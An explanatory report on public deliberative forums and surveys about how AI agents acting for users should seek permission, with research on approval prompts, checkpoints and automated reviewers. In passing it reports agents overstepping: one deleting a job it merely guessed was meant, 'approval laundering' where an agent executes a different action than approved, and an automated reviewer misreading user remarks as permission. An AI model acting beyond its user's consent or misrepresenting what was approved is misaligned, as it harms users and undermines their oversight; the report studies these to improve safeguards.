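# What deliberating publics wanted from AI agents acting on users' behalf

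## How the public was asked about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions for a user, such as booking a table or paying a bill, rather than only answering questions. Its developers have to decide how it should behave, such as when it should stop and ask the user and what it may remember about them. Since 2024, three large exercises have asked the public about such decisions. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum in five countries in October 2024. In November 2025, the same lab brought six companies together for the Industry-Wide Forum, with participants from the United States and India. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research lab, asked about agents in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, a recurring survey of about a thousand people across many countries.

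Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister by train on Friday. A chatbot can list the departures and explain which fares are refundable, but she picks the train and buys the ticket herself, so a wrong answer does no harm until she acts on it. An agent can also open the railway's site, choose a departure, enter her name, pay with her stored card and send her sister the arrival time. Handing over a task in this way is called delegation. If the agent misreads the date, it buys her a ticket for the wrong day.

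A designer must choose what the agent does at several points in the errand. It can pause before the payment, the last and binding step, and wait for the user's final approval. It can reuse the aisle seat she asked for last month or ask her again. It can send the message to the sister under the user's name alone or add a note that an AI system wrote it. People who have never used an agent can answer questions about such choices, though many will be thinking about them for the first time.

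The organisers' definitions of an agent shifted slightly between the two forums. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), which covers the October 2024 event, defines an agent as AI that responds to prompts by "performing actions for you, or on your behalf". *People Shaping AI*, the lab's account of the Industry-Wide Forum, describes systems that "reason, plan, and act on behalf of users". The later wording omits the prompt and adds planning. If the briefing materials changed in the same way, participants in 2025 were judging somewhat more independent systems.

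### How a deliberative poll works

Both Stanford forums were deliberative polls. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the method in 1988 because ordinary polls collect answers even from people who have never considered the question. The lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* attributes this problem to "rational ignorance", meaning that learning about a public issue takes time and people have little reason to do it. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample, gives the same people balanced information and a chance to discuss it, then surveys them again. Opinions can change a lot between the two surveys. When South Koreans deliberated on unification in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%.

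In the original design, participants spent a weekend together in one place, but the AI forums met online by video. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the fullest description of the online procedure in its account of a related forum, held by Meta and Stanford in November 2025, where 319 Americans discussed AI glasses. This section uses that forum as its example.

Polling firms first recruit a sample meant to mirror each country's population. Meta offers participants technology, an internet connection and childcare where they need them, because without this help the sample would lean towards people with good internet access and free time. Participants are also paid for their time, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three polls on Stanford's online platform.

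Everyone then takes the first survey, before seeing any material. It records what people think when the question reaches them cold.

Participants then receive a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each proposal, as Fishkin and Luskin explain in *The Academic debate*. For the forum on glasses, an advisory committee vetted a text that defined the technology, described its uses and limitations, and listed the advantages and drawbacks of each policy on the agenda. Participants could also watch a video version, and 56.5% of them put questions to a chatbot that drew only on the briefing.

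The organisers then assign participants at random to small groups. Meta describes groups of 8 to 10 people, while *Beyond Polarization* describes groups of typically 5 to 12. Fishkin's original design relied on trained human moderators. Online, software moderates instead, managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who have been silent, intervening when someone is uncivil and moving the group on to the next proposal. Near the end of a session, each group drafts, edits and ranks questions for the experts.

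The experts answer questions in a plenary session that all the groups attend. Organisers choose experts who disagree with one another. Small groups and plenaries alternate until the agenda is finished. Participants then take the second survey, which repeats the questions of the first.

A control group answers both surveys and does nothing in between. News about AI reaches everybody in the intervening period, and answering a question once may change how a person answers it the next time. Both influences act on the control group as well, so a subtraction removes them:

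effect of deliberation = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

If support for a proposal rose by 12 points among participants and by 3 among controls, deliberation would account for 9 of those 12 points. This calculation is fair only if the two groups start out alike. At the forum on glasses, the groups closely matched in age, gender, education and urban or rural residence, and their initial ratings differed significantly on only two proposals. But the lab's tables of opinion change for that event give figures only for participants, so outside readers cannot do the subtraction for each proposal.

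### What the percentages mean

Participants rate each proposal separately on a numerical scale, apparently from 0 to 10. The lab publishes the average rating and the percentages of people who oppose the proposal, are in the middle, support it or have no answer. Two common ways of reading election polls don't work for these figures.

Support for rival proposals can add up to more than 100%. After deliberation, 85.5% of the Americans discussing AI glasses supported a design in which the glasses capture only what the wearer tells them to, and 46.0% supported one in which the glasses work out what to capture but ask permission first. At least three in ten participants must have backed both. High support for a proposal therefore means that people find it acceptable, though they may not prefer it to every alternative.

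Support for a design can also rise without opinion becoming more favorable overall. Backing for the design that asks permission rose from 41.3% to 46.0%, but opposition also rose, from 29.4% to 32.9%, while the share with no answer fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. The average rating barely changed, from 5.57 to 5.61, a difference well within chance. Discussion had helped undecided people make up their minds, some for the design and some against it. Opinion did shift in favor of the design that leaves capture to the wearer. Support rose 13 points, opposition fell 5 points, and the average rating rose from 7.95 to 8.59.

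The forums are meant to produce "informed" opinion, and the test questions at the event on glasses partly show how informed participants became. The share who could pick out an accurate description of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, rose from 51.2% before deliberation to 78.7% afterwards. The share who correctly answered what kind of data large language models use barely changed, from 12.0% to 13.4%. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports a similar pattern in the 2024 forum, where participants came to understand some facts about AI better but still struggled with the technical ones. They learned more about the choices than about how the technology works. That may be enough for questions such as whether an agent should ask before paying.

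### The three exercises

| | Meta Community Forum | Industry-Wide Forum | Global Dialogues, sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2024 | November 2025 | 2025 |
| Countries | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | India, United States | About 60 to 70 |
| Sample | 887 participants; 1,033 controls | 503 participants | 1,037 respondents |
| Organisers | Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab | The Stanford lab with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal | Collective Intelligence Project, using Prolific and Remesh |
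| Guiding questions | How should agents personalise their help and take the initiative? How should agents and users interact? | How should people use agents? Where do agents offer the most value? | How far do people trust agents to act for them? Which trade-offs will they accept? |
| Method | Five national deliberative polls on nineteen proposals | Deliberative poll | Online survey with voting on other people's answers |

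The October 2024 forum grew out of an earlier one on chatbots, which Meta and Stanford held in October 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The first forum dealt with general principles. For the second, the organisers wanted specific trade-offs and participants from the Global South, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, so the nineteen proposals were concrete. On memory, for example, participants rated designs in which the user actively chooses what the agent remembers, the agent remembers by default (unless the user changes the setting), or the agent asks once and never again. Other proposals dealt with emotional cues (signs of a user's feelings in words, voice or face) and with agents that help people manage their relationships.

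CDDRL reports that large majorities of participants had used AI before the forum, for example nearly 70% in Turkey. But in 2024 few people anywhere had let an agent spend their money, which is a different experience from using a chatbot.

The organisers recruited each national sample independently, and each of the five countries deliberated on its own, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab advises readers to treat the forum as five independent deliberations. The 887 participants are therefore not a sample of any single population. An average across the five countries would give South Africa the same weight as India, which has more than twenty times as many people, and would not describe the opinion of any particular public. The forum can show whether five publics arrived at similar views after discussing the same proposals separately.

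Each of those publics is a fairly small sample. If the five were of equal size, each had about 177 members. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a percentage p is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which comes to about 7 percentage points when opinion splits evenly and n is 177. A difference between two such countries has to reach roughly 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With about 250 people in each country, the Industry-Wide Forum does only a little better, at around 6 points for each. These margins are probably too generous, because people who have spent hours in the same small group influence one another and their final answers are not fully independent. Changes over time are easier to detect than differences between countries, since the same people answer twice.

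The Industry-Wide Forum began with four companies, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* named as Meta, Oracle, PayPal and Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses. Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash joined later. The presence of PayPal and DoorDash suggests that the agents in question order things and pay for them. The 2024 forum had concentrated on how an agent should treat its user. In this one, participants considered which tasks they would hand over at all, and which safeguards, such as final approval, might change their answer. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists guardrails and user controls among the topics participants deliberated on.

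Companies that sell agents thus helped bring about an inquiry into what agents should do. The Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American civil liberties group) and Indian academics served as outside reviewers, checking the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Some of them also sat on the expert panels.

The Industry-Wide Forum took place in the same month as the forum on AI glasses, and the two are easy to mix up. The lab's report on the glasses says that 47.2% of American participants felt after deliberation that AI had positive impacts on their lives, but it gives this figure under the names of both events. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced another Industry-Wide Forum for 2026 with more companies. In May 2026, the lab's list of its AI events, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative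 Experiments*, did not include it.

### Global Dialogues as a survey

The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues with Prolific, which recruits the respondents, and Remesh, which supplies the software they use to answer. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study published by Prolific, describes the procedure. Prolific divides the world into regions and samples each in proportion to its population, so if 8.5% of humanity lives in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample comes from there. In regions where it has many members, Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country. Where it has few, it fills places on a first-come, first-served basis. The questions are available in seven languages, and a session lasts about 30 minutes.

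Respondents type some answers in their own words. Remesh translates these answers and shows them to other respondents to vote on, and an algorithm ranks them by how widely people agree. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* explains that partner organisations can contribute questions. The partner in the sixth round was the Industry-Wide Forum. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says the questions explored how far people would trust agents and what they would give up for convenience or speed.

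The project calls its method deliberation, including in the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. Participants vote on statements written by strangers, which exposes them to other people's opinions in a way that an ordinary questionnaire does not. But the procedure Banks describes has no briefing with arguments for and against, no small groups and no experts, and respondents do not answer the same questions before and after. Half an hour would hardly leave time for these steps. Global Dialogues is therefore closer to a survey than to a deliberative poll. Its percentages record what people thought when they encountered the question, so they are comparable to the "before" column of a Stanford table, not the "after" column.

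In reply to a reader's question about methods, the Collective Intelligence Project called the sixth round a "stratified representative sample" of 1,000 people from around 70 countries. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, count 1,037 people from about 60 countries and describe the sampling as purposive, meaning that recruiters sought people to fill categories rather than drawing them at random. Hadfield's contact address is at the project, so this less flattering description also comes from within the project.

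Hadfield and Konya also measured the gap between the sample and the world. They divide humanity into groups, for instance by country, gender and age together, and compare each group's share of the sample (p) with its share of the population (q):

index = 1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|

A sample that matches the population perfectly scores 1. If half of a population were rural but only a fifth of the sample was, the index would be 0.7, because 30% of the sample would have to switch from urban to rural. The sixth round scores 0.995 on gender, 0.802 on continent, and 0.341 on country, gender and age combined. Some of that last shortfall is unavoidable, because a thousand people cannot fill 2,699 groups in proportion. Even an ideal sample of that size would score only 0.792. The rest of the shortfall arises because respondents are concentrated in certain countries and in cities. The round scores 0.406 on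 country combined with urban or rural residence, although this division has far fewer groups and an ideal sample could match it almost perfectly.

Analysts can correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to people from thinly covered groups, but this makes the estimates less precise because a few respondents' quirks then count for many millions of people. Hadfield and Konya express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would yield the same precision. Weighting by country, gender and age cuts the sixth round from 1,037 respondents to the equivalent of about 386, and leaving out respondents who fall outside the groups in the population data cuts it to 202. By the formula given earlier, the margin of error then grows from 3 points to about 7, close to that of a single country in the 2024 forum. With a margin that size, a finding that eight in ten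 people want agents to ask first still shows a clear majority, but a gap of a few points between younger and older respondents could be due to chance.

The three exercises also share some of their organisers. Meta took part in both Stanford forums, and the Collective Intelligence Project advised the Industry-Wide Forum, reviewed its briefing materials and gave it findings from the sixth round, as the Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* recounts. Agreement among their results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected studies would be, although the respondents were different people and most lived in different countries.

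## The view that agents should ask before they act

In the sixth round of Global Dialogues, about eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if asking makes them slower. The Collective Intelligence Project gives handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics as examples of these settings. Agents that ask first are called permission-seeking.

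The project's summary paraphrases the question rather than quoting it. "Ask before acting" could mean one question at the outset or a question before every action, and the paraphrase does not specify how much slower the agent would be. The dataset is open, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, so researchers can look up the wording. Hardly any respondents had let an AI system handle their money, so most were also predicting how they would feel.

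### The case for asking first

The Collective Intelligence Project found that respondents valued efficiency and convenience, but not at the expense of control. Someone who thinks this way can object to an agent buying a flight without asking, even if the flight is a sensible choice. CDDRL describes participants in the 2024 forum as positive about agents but still keen to control their interactions with them. Support for the claim that more proactive agents are intrusive fell as participants deliberated.

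Consent is a second reason to ask, because a request rarely covers everything the agent will have to decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the company's programming agent, gives an example from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a group of computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had agreed to cancel a job, but perhaps not that one, which could have belonged to a colleague. The agent could have settled this by asking which job the user meant. Participants in the 2024 forum likewise preferred agents that ask clarifying questions before they produce anything.

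Errors are also easiest to fix before the agent acts on them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial agents. In a travel-planning task, the agent's list of actions recorded a click on July 4th as the start date, while the screenshot showed July 9th selected. One participant regretted that the agent had carried on after a run went wrong early: "If it had stopped there, maybe I could have clarified".

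Asking first is easy to defend in the settings that Global Dialogues covered, provided that the user reads the question. An unnecessary question takes a few seconds of the user's time, whereas an agent that fails to ask a necessary one can lose the user the price of a flight or, in a medical case, harm somebody's health.

How often people say they want agents to ask first depends on how researchers pose the question. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine of 45 everyday tasks and, for each task they wanted AI to do at least a little of, described in their own words how AI should do it. Only 8.8% of these answers mentioned keeping a right to review, approve, choose or override, while 66.2% described the AI helping, suggesting or working alongside the person, and 48.0% described it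 doing the task itself (an answer could fall into several categories).

The 8.8% probably understates the demand for control, since people leave out what they take for granted, and someone who asks for suggestions presumably intends to decide. But the drop from eight in ten to fewer than one in ten shows that many people who endorse permission-seeking when asked about it in a survey would not bring it up themselves. They may care more about directing the agent than about being asked. Results from the forum on AI glasses also suggest this, since glasses that wait for the wearer's instructions got far more support than glasses that ask permission.

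### Four forms of control

Summaries of these exercises use "control", "consent" and "approval" for at least four different arrangements. With permission before starting, the user agrees to a task or a plan for it, and the agent then works alone. With final approval, the agent prepares everything but asks the user before taking the last, binding step. With a report afterwards, the agent tells the user what it has done. With an undo option, the user can reverse what the agent has done.

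Global Dialogues asked about agents that seek permission before acting, and its respondents also wanted mistakes to be easy to undo. The 2024 forum dealt mainly with visibility. Participants preferred agents that are open about the tasks they complete, and CDDRL reports that they were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously in ways they could not see. They also favored clarifying questions before the work starts, but a question such as "window or aisle?" collects information rather than asking permission to book. The Industry-Wide Forum asked about what the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes as "requiring approval before finalizing an action", which made participants more open to high-risk tasks. A company that cites the eight-in-ten finding to justify a single confirmation before payment is therefore making an inference, because some of those respondents may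 have wanted the agent to ask much earlier.

An invented example shows how far the four differ in practice. A man asks an agent to book a trip for himself and his mother, leaving on 4 July. The agent has twelve steps to complete:

1. check his calendar
2. search for flights
3. select the flights
4. enter the passengers' names
5. choose seats
6. search for hotels
7. select a hotel
8. enter the guests' details
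9. pay the airline
10. pay the hotel
11. add the trip to his calendar
12. email the itinerary to his mother

At step 3, the agent selects 9 July by mistake.

| Form of control | Exercise that asked about it | Interruptions | What happens to the wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before starting | Global Dialogues | 1 | He has agreed to 4 July and sees nothing more |
| Final approval | Industry-Wide Forum | 1, or 2 if he approves each payment separately | He can catch it before any money moves |
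| Report afterwards | 2024 forum | 0 | He finds out once he has paid |
| Ability to undo | Global Dialogues | 0 | He can reverse it if he notices and the airline and hotel allow it |

An agent that asks before every step would interrupt him twelve times. The Global Dialogues finding, as worded, also fits that design, although few respondents can have pictured it.

Final approval works best in this example because it interrupts the user only once or twice and comes before the loss, but it has two weaknesses. First, by the time he notices the wrong date, the agent has chosen seats and a hotel for the wrong days and has to repeat steps 3 to 8. Second, it works only if the confirmation screen shows what the agent actually selected. In the run that Zhou and colleagues observed, the agent's own list had the right date but the website had the wrong one. A screen built from that list would show 4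 July, and a careful reader would approve the wrong flight. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research that calls this problem "approval laundering", in which the agent executes a different action from the one the user approved.

The four forms also work well together. An agent can interrupt the traveller only once, to ask before paying, then report what it did and leave a way to undo it.

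### Do people read the prompts?

The main objection to permission-seeking agents is that people stop reading the questions. The best evidence comes from programmers, whose agents have asked for permission for longer and more often than any others. Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

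A high approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads every word will approve 97 of them. A test of whether users are paying attention has to include requests they should refuse.

Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid testers responded when a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary approval prompt partway through a coding session. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

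Two features of the experiment might make the result worse than it would be in ordinary use. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had gone through fifty prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, these factors would have to explain a great deal of the result for the true rate of detection to be reassuring.

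Users' settings are consistent with this. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 105 of which involved user review. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. For example, a prompt to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

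Even an attentive user can't make an informed decision from an uninformative prompt, so the prompt itself has to improve. Computer security research found both inattention and uninformative prompts to be problems long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recounts that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app, and that they accepted consent dialogs almost automatically when these looked like familiar boilerplate. How well a warning worked depended strongly on its design.

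When people say they want to be asked but then click through the prompts, their clicking is poor evidence of what they really want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A person can want control over important decisions and still be unable to give the two-hundredth prompt of the day the attention it needs.

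Experienced users seem to keep control by watching the agent and intervening rather than by approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New Claude Code users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. This approach works only if users can see what the agent is doing, which fits the discomfort participants in the 2024 forum felt about agents whose work they could not see.

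Watching an agent work suits a programmer at a screen better than someone who has asked it to arrange a trip and gone to make dinner. Six of the eight people Zhou and colleagues observed said that even though they could take control, they were unsure when to check on the agent. If the agent never pauses, the user has to watch it constantly or risk missing the moment to step in.

It is unclear how far the findings about programmers apply to the people in Global Dialogues. A single trip produces a dozen prompts at most, and "Pay the airline for two tickets on 9 July?" is much easier to understand than a line of code. But an agent that also handles the shopping, the post and the bills could reach fifty prompts within days, and the later ones would look much like the earlier ones. Respondents accepted that an agent would be slower if it asked permission. As far as the published paraphrase shows,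 they were not asked whether they would also give each prompt their attention, which programmers turned out to be unwilling or unable to keep doing. The Collective Intelligence Project itself acknowledges that more oversight takes more effort.

### Fewer confirmations in better places

Defenders of permission-seeking agents can reply that the evidence counts against frequent prompts, not against asking. Their best support comes from Claude Code, whose users reject 3% of requests to carry out an individual action but 39% of plans presented for approval. Part of the gap must exist because plans leave more room for disagreement about taste and approach, so rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean catching a danger. Still, users who reject 39% of plans must be looking at them.

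Zhou and colleagues tested having users check an agent's work at some steps, rather than only at the end or at every step. Neither of those options had appealed to their first eight participants. Seven disliked checking only at the end, and one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". The researchers then built a model that places checks where they save the most time. When a check reveals a mistake, the user returns to the last point known to be correct, inspects each step until they find the faulty one, and corrects it. The agent then repeats the work from there. Checking more often takes more time but leaves fewer steps to search and repeat after a mistake.

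The twelve-step booking can illustrate the trade-off with a simplified version of the model and some invented numbers. Suppose that the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, that it takes a minute to make a check, to inspect a step or to repeat one, and that every correction works. If the user checks after every k steps, then:

expected minutes = (12 ÷ k) × [1 + (1 − 0.95ᵏ) × (k + 1)]

The first factor is the number of checks. Inside the brackets, 1 is the minute each check takes, and 1 − 0.95ᵏ is the chance that something has gone wrong since the last check. Under these assumptions, finding and repairing a mistake always takes k + 1 minutes, because a later mistake takes longer to find but leaves fewer steps to repeat.

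Checking every step takes 13.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.0 minutes for a single check at the end and 5.7 for two checks, after steps 6 and 12. Which schedule is quickest depends on how reliable the agent is. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, a single check at the end is quickest, taking 2.5 minutes compared with 2.8 for two checks.

In the researchers' experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. People finished in 13.54% less time when the model placed the checks than when there was one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the model's checks. So people will accept extra interruptions if each is useful. However, the researchers had built errors into the tasks, which gave participants more reason to pay attention than someone whose agent has booked thirty trips without a mistake.

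The model also accounts only for time, and it assumes that the agent can fix any mistake by repeating the work. That works for a wrongly chosen seat but may not for a non-refundable ticket. A more reliable agent therefore needs fewer checks along the way, but it still has reason to ask before paying.

Several designs decide when the agent should ask based on an action's consequences instead of its timing. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and asks the user about the rest. It sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. In the booking, the agent could search and fill in forms without asking. It would ask only about the two payments and perhaps the email to his mother, which makes two or three questions instead of twelve. *Let the Agent Do It?*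 proposes that prompts also show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings where recovery is difficult. Programmers' tools can cut prompts further by confining the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where its mistakes do little damage. Sandboxing reduced the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). It helps least with the tasks that most worried the public, because nobody can put an airline's payment page in a sandbox.

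A more radical answer is to have another AI system review the actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In the experiment with paid testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the humans blocked 13.6%. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user.

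That is a strong argument against relying on a tired human to catch dangerous actions. But respondents in Global Dialogues also wanted consent, and an automatic reviewer can only infer whether the user has given it. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, Anthropic's own system let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A reviewer that looks for harm is also unlikely to block a harmless booking at a hotel the traveller would never have chosen.

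Automatic review also happens out of the user's sight. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a review of 21 proposed designs and 5 commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between approving things repeatedly and trusting an automated check they cannot inspect. The publics in these exercises asked for neither. A question before each payment or other irreversible step, with the real date and price on the screen, comes closer to what they described. Such questions are rare enough that people might keep reading them.

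## The view that agents may act alone on low-risk tasks

An agent that asks before each payment or other irreversible step still does most of the work alone. Many people accept this, at least for small tasks. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum supported using agents for repetitive and low-risk work, and Americans surveyed in 2026 would let agents handle a fair amount of their travel planning and everyday correspondence.

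### The case for delegation

Most errands are dull, and little happens if one goes wrong. Suppose a man's agent reorders coffee filters whenever he runs low. This saves him five minutes each time and the trouble of remembering. If the agent picks the wrong size, he loses a few dollars. If it asked him before every order, he would lose some of the time he wanted to save.

A simple rule captures this reasoning. If the man would make no mistakes himself, handing over a task pays when:

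value of the time saved > chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake

Suppose a user values his time at $24 an hour and his agent gets 5% of tasks wrong. Having the agent order filters saves him $2 worth of time per order. If a wrong pack costs $6, mistakes cost him 30 cents per order on average. Having it book a non-refundable $600 flight might save him 40 minutes, worth $16, but mistakes would cost him $30 on average.

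Final approval can reverse that result. If he spends two minutes checking the flight before the agent pays, and catches four in five mistakes, the time saved is still worth $15.20 and the average loss falls to $6. Delegation is worthwhile as long as he catches at least about half of the mistakes. But if he were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the average loss would be about $26, and he would do better to book the flight himself.

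With thirty such errands a month, there is a nearly four in five chance that at least one goes wrong. The man still comes out well ahead, because he saves $60 worth of time a month and loses about $9 to mistakes. He does worse if the agent keeps making the same mistake. An agent that has recorded the wrong filter size will order it every month until he notices, which may take a while because he handed the task over to stop thinking about it.

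It can also be hard to tell in advance which tasks are low-risk. For example, cancelling a subscription that looks unused could delete a family's photographs if they are stored there.

The Collective Intelligence Project concluded from Global Dialogues that people may accept agents under "recoverable conditions", in which they keep human judgment, transparency and recourse (a remedy for errors, such as a refund). This fits the view that agents may act alone on low-risk tasks, because mistakes do less harm when they are easy to reverse, so agents can reasonably do a wider range of tasks alone.

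### Tasks and safeguards in the Industry-Wide Forum

Participants in the forum roughly agreed with this rule. According to Meta, they supported agents that automate repetitive or lower-risk tasks, and were cautious about agents handling complex, high-risk tasks in medicine and finance. They were more open to agents acting autonomously if the agents came with privacy protection or with user controls such as final approval. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives the same account. It presents the safeguards as a way to build trust while agents are new, so the limits people want on autonomous action could later change.

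Neither organisation's public summary gives figures from before and after deliberation for any proposal, or separates American and Indian participants' views on these tasks. Meta refers readers to a longer Stanford report, and the lab offers a full briefing on request.

The summaries don't give figures, so "more open" could mean, for example, that adding final approval raised support for agents in medical tasks from 30% to 45%, still short of a majority, or from 50% to 80%. They also don't show whether participants became more open to risky tasks as they deliberated or liked the safeguards from the start. A company planning an agent that pays hospital bills after a single confirmation could not tell from the summaries whether most people would accept it.

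The summaries also don't make clear what participants thought of tasks that are both repetitive and risky, such as paying rent or reordering a prescription. Sending rent to the wrong account could be expensive, and a mistake with a prescription could harm someone's health. Final approval may protect the user less for these tasks, because it is easy to approve a monthly prompt without reading it.

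Support for using an agent on a task also does not mean that the agent may settle every detail alone. Participants in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture, but wanted agents to learn about that culture from the user instead of inferring it from location or language. Suppose a woman in Hyderabad asks an agent to order her lunch. Even though the order is cheap and easy to replace, an agent that guessed from her location whether she eats meat would be making the kind of assumption participants disliked.

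### How opinion moved in the 2024 forum

Participants in the 2024 forum rated factual claims about agents as well as proposals for how agents should behave. CDDRL reports that approval fell during deliberation for the claim that more proactive agents are intrusive. A proactive agent acts before being told to, for example by checking its user in for a flight. Approval rose for the claims that agents help people become more creative and that their efficiency "is saving many companies a lot of time and resources".

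Approval also fell after deliberation for the claim that people will feel less lonely with AI. This offers some reassurance that the forum, which was organised with Meta, did not simply persuade participants to favour the technology.

CDDRL gives only the direction of these changes, so most participants may still have considered proactive agents intrusive at the end. The efficiency claim is about companies, and a traveller can believe that an airline saves money by using agents and still prefer to speak to staff. Participants also remained less comfortable with agents whose work they could not see, so they may have come to accept initiative as long as they could follow what the agent was doing.

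*Comparing African Voices on AI*, a conference abstract by Tsoi, reports that 92% of Nigerian participants in this forum agreed that "having AI agents complete tasks autonomously will save users' time". Tsoi concludes that Nigerians were more supportive of AI autonomy than South Africans, but the statement is only about whether agents will save time. A person who expects an agent to save time may still dislike the choices it makes or the data it needs.

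The 92% agreement shows that nearly all Nigerian participants accepted the main premise of the case for delegation. But it is weak evidence of which tasks they would delegate, because even a firm opponent of autonomous agents could agree with the statement.

### What Americans would hand over

Wheeler and colleagues provide much more detail about particular tasks. They surveyed 289 Americans from April to July 2026 about 45 tasks, five from each of nine areas of life. Each respondent was given one randomly chosen task per area, which produced 2,601 answers and let the researchers compare how the same people felt about different areas, such as travel and health.

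The survey's respondents did not deliberate. They received a definition of an AI agent and short descriptions of hypothetical tasks, but no arguments for or against delegating them. The researchers found some of these AI users through their own contacts. More than half used language models at least daily, just over half were under 35, and 61.9% had a positive view of AI. In a 2025 Pew survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The results therefore probably overstate how much the American public would delegate.

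Respondents said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. The researchers scored the answers from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| Area | Examples of tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels, making packing lists | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting emails, scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Making flashcards, practising a language | 2.26 |
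| Household | Finding recipes, adjusting the heating | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Tracking a budget, managing subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Preparing expense claims, reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Tracking medication, planning workouts | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories, editing videos | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

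With 289 answers in each area, differences of less than about 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The order in the middle of the table therefore means little, but travel clearly ranks above creative work, and mental health clearly comes last.

Across all areas, respondents chose to hand over "the entire amount" of a task in only 15.0% of answers, "a lot" in 25.8% and "none" in 16.0%. They chose to hand over the whole task in 25.3% of answers about communication, and none of it in 31.8% of answers about mental health.

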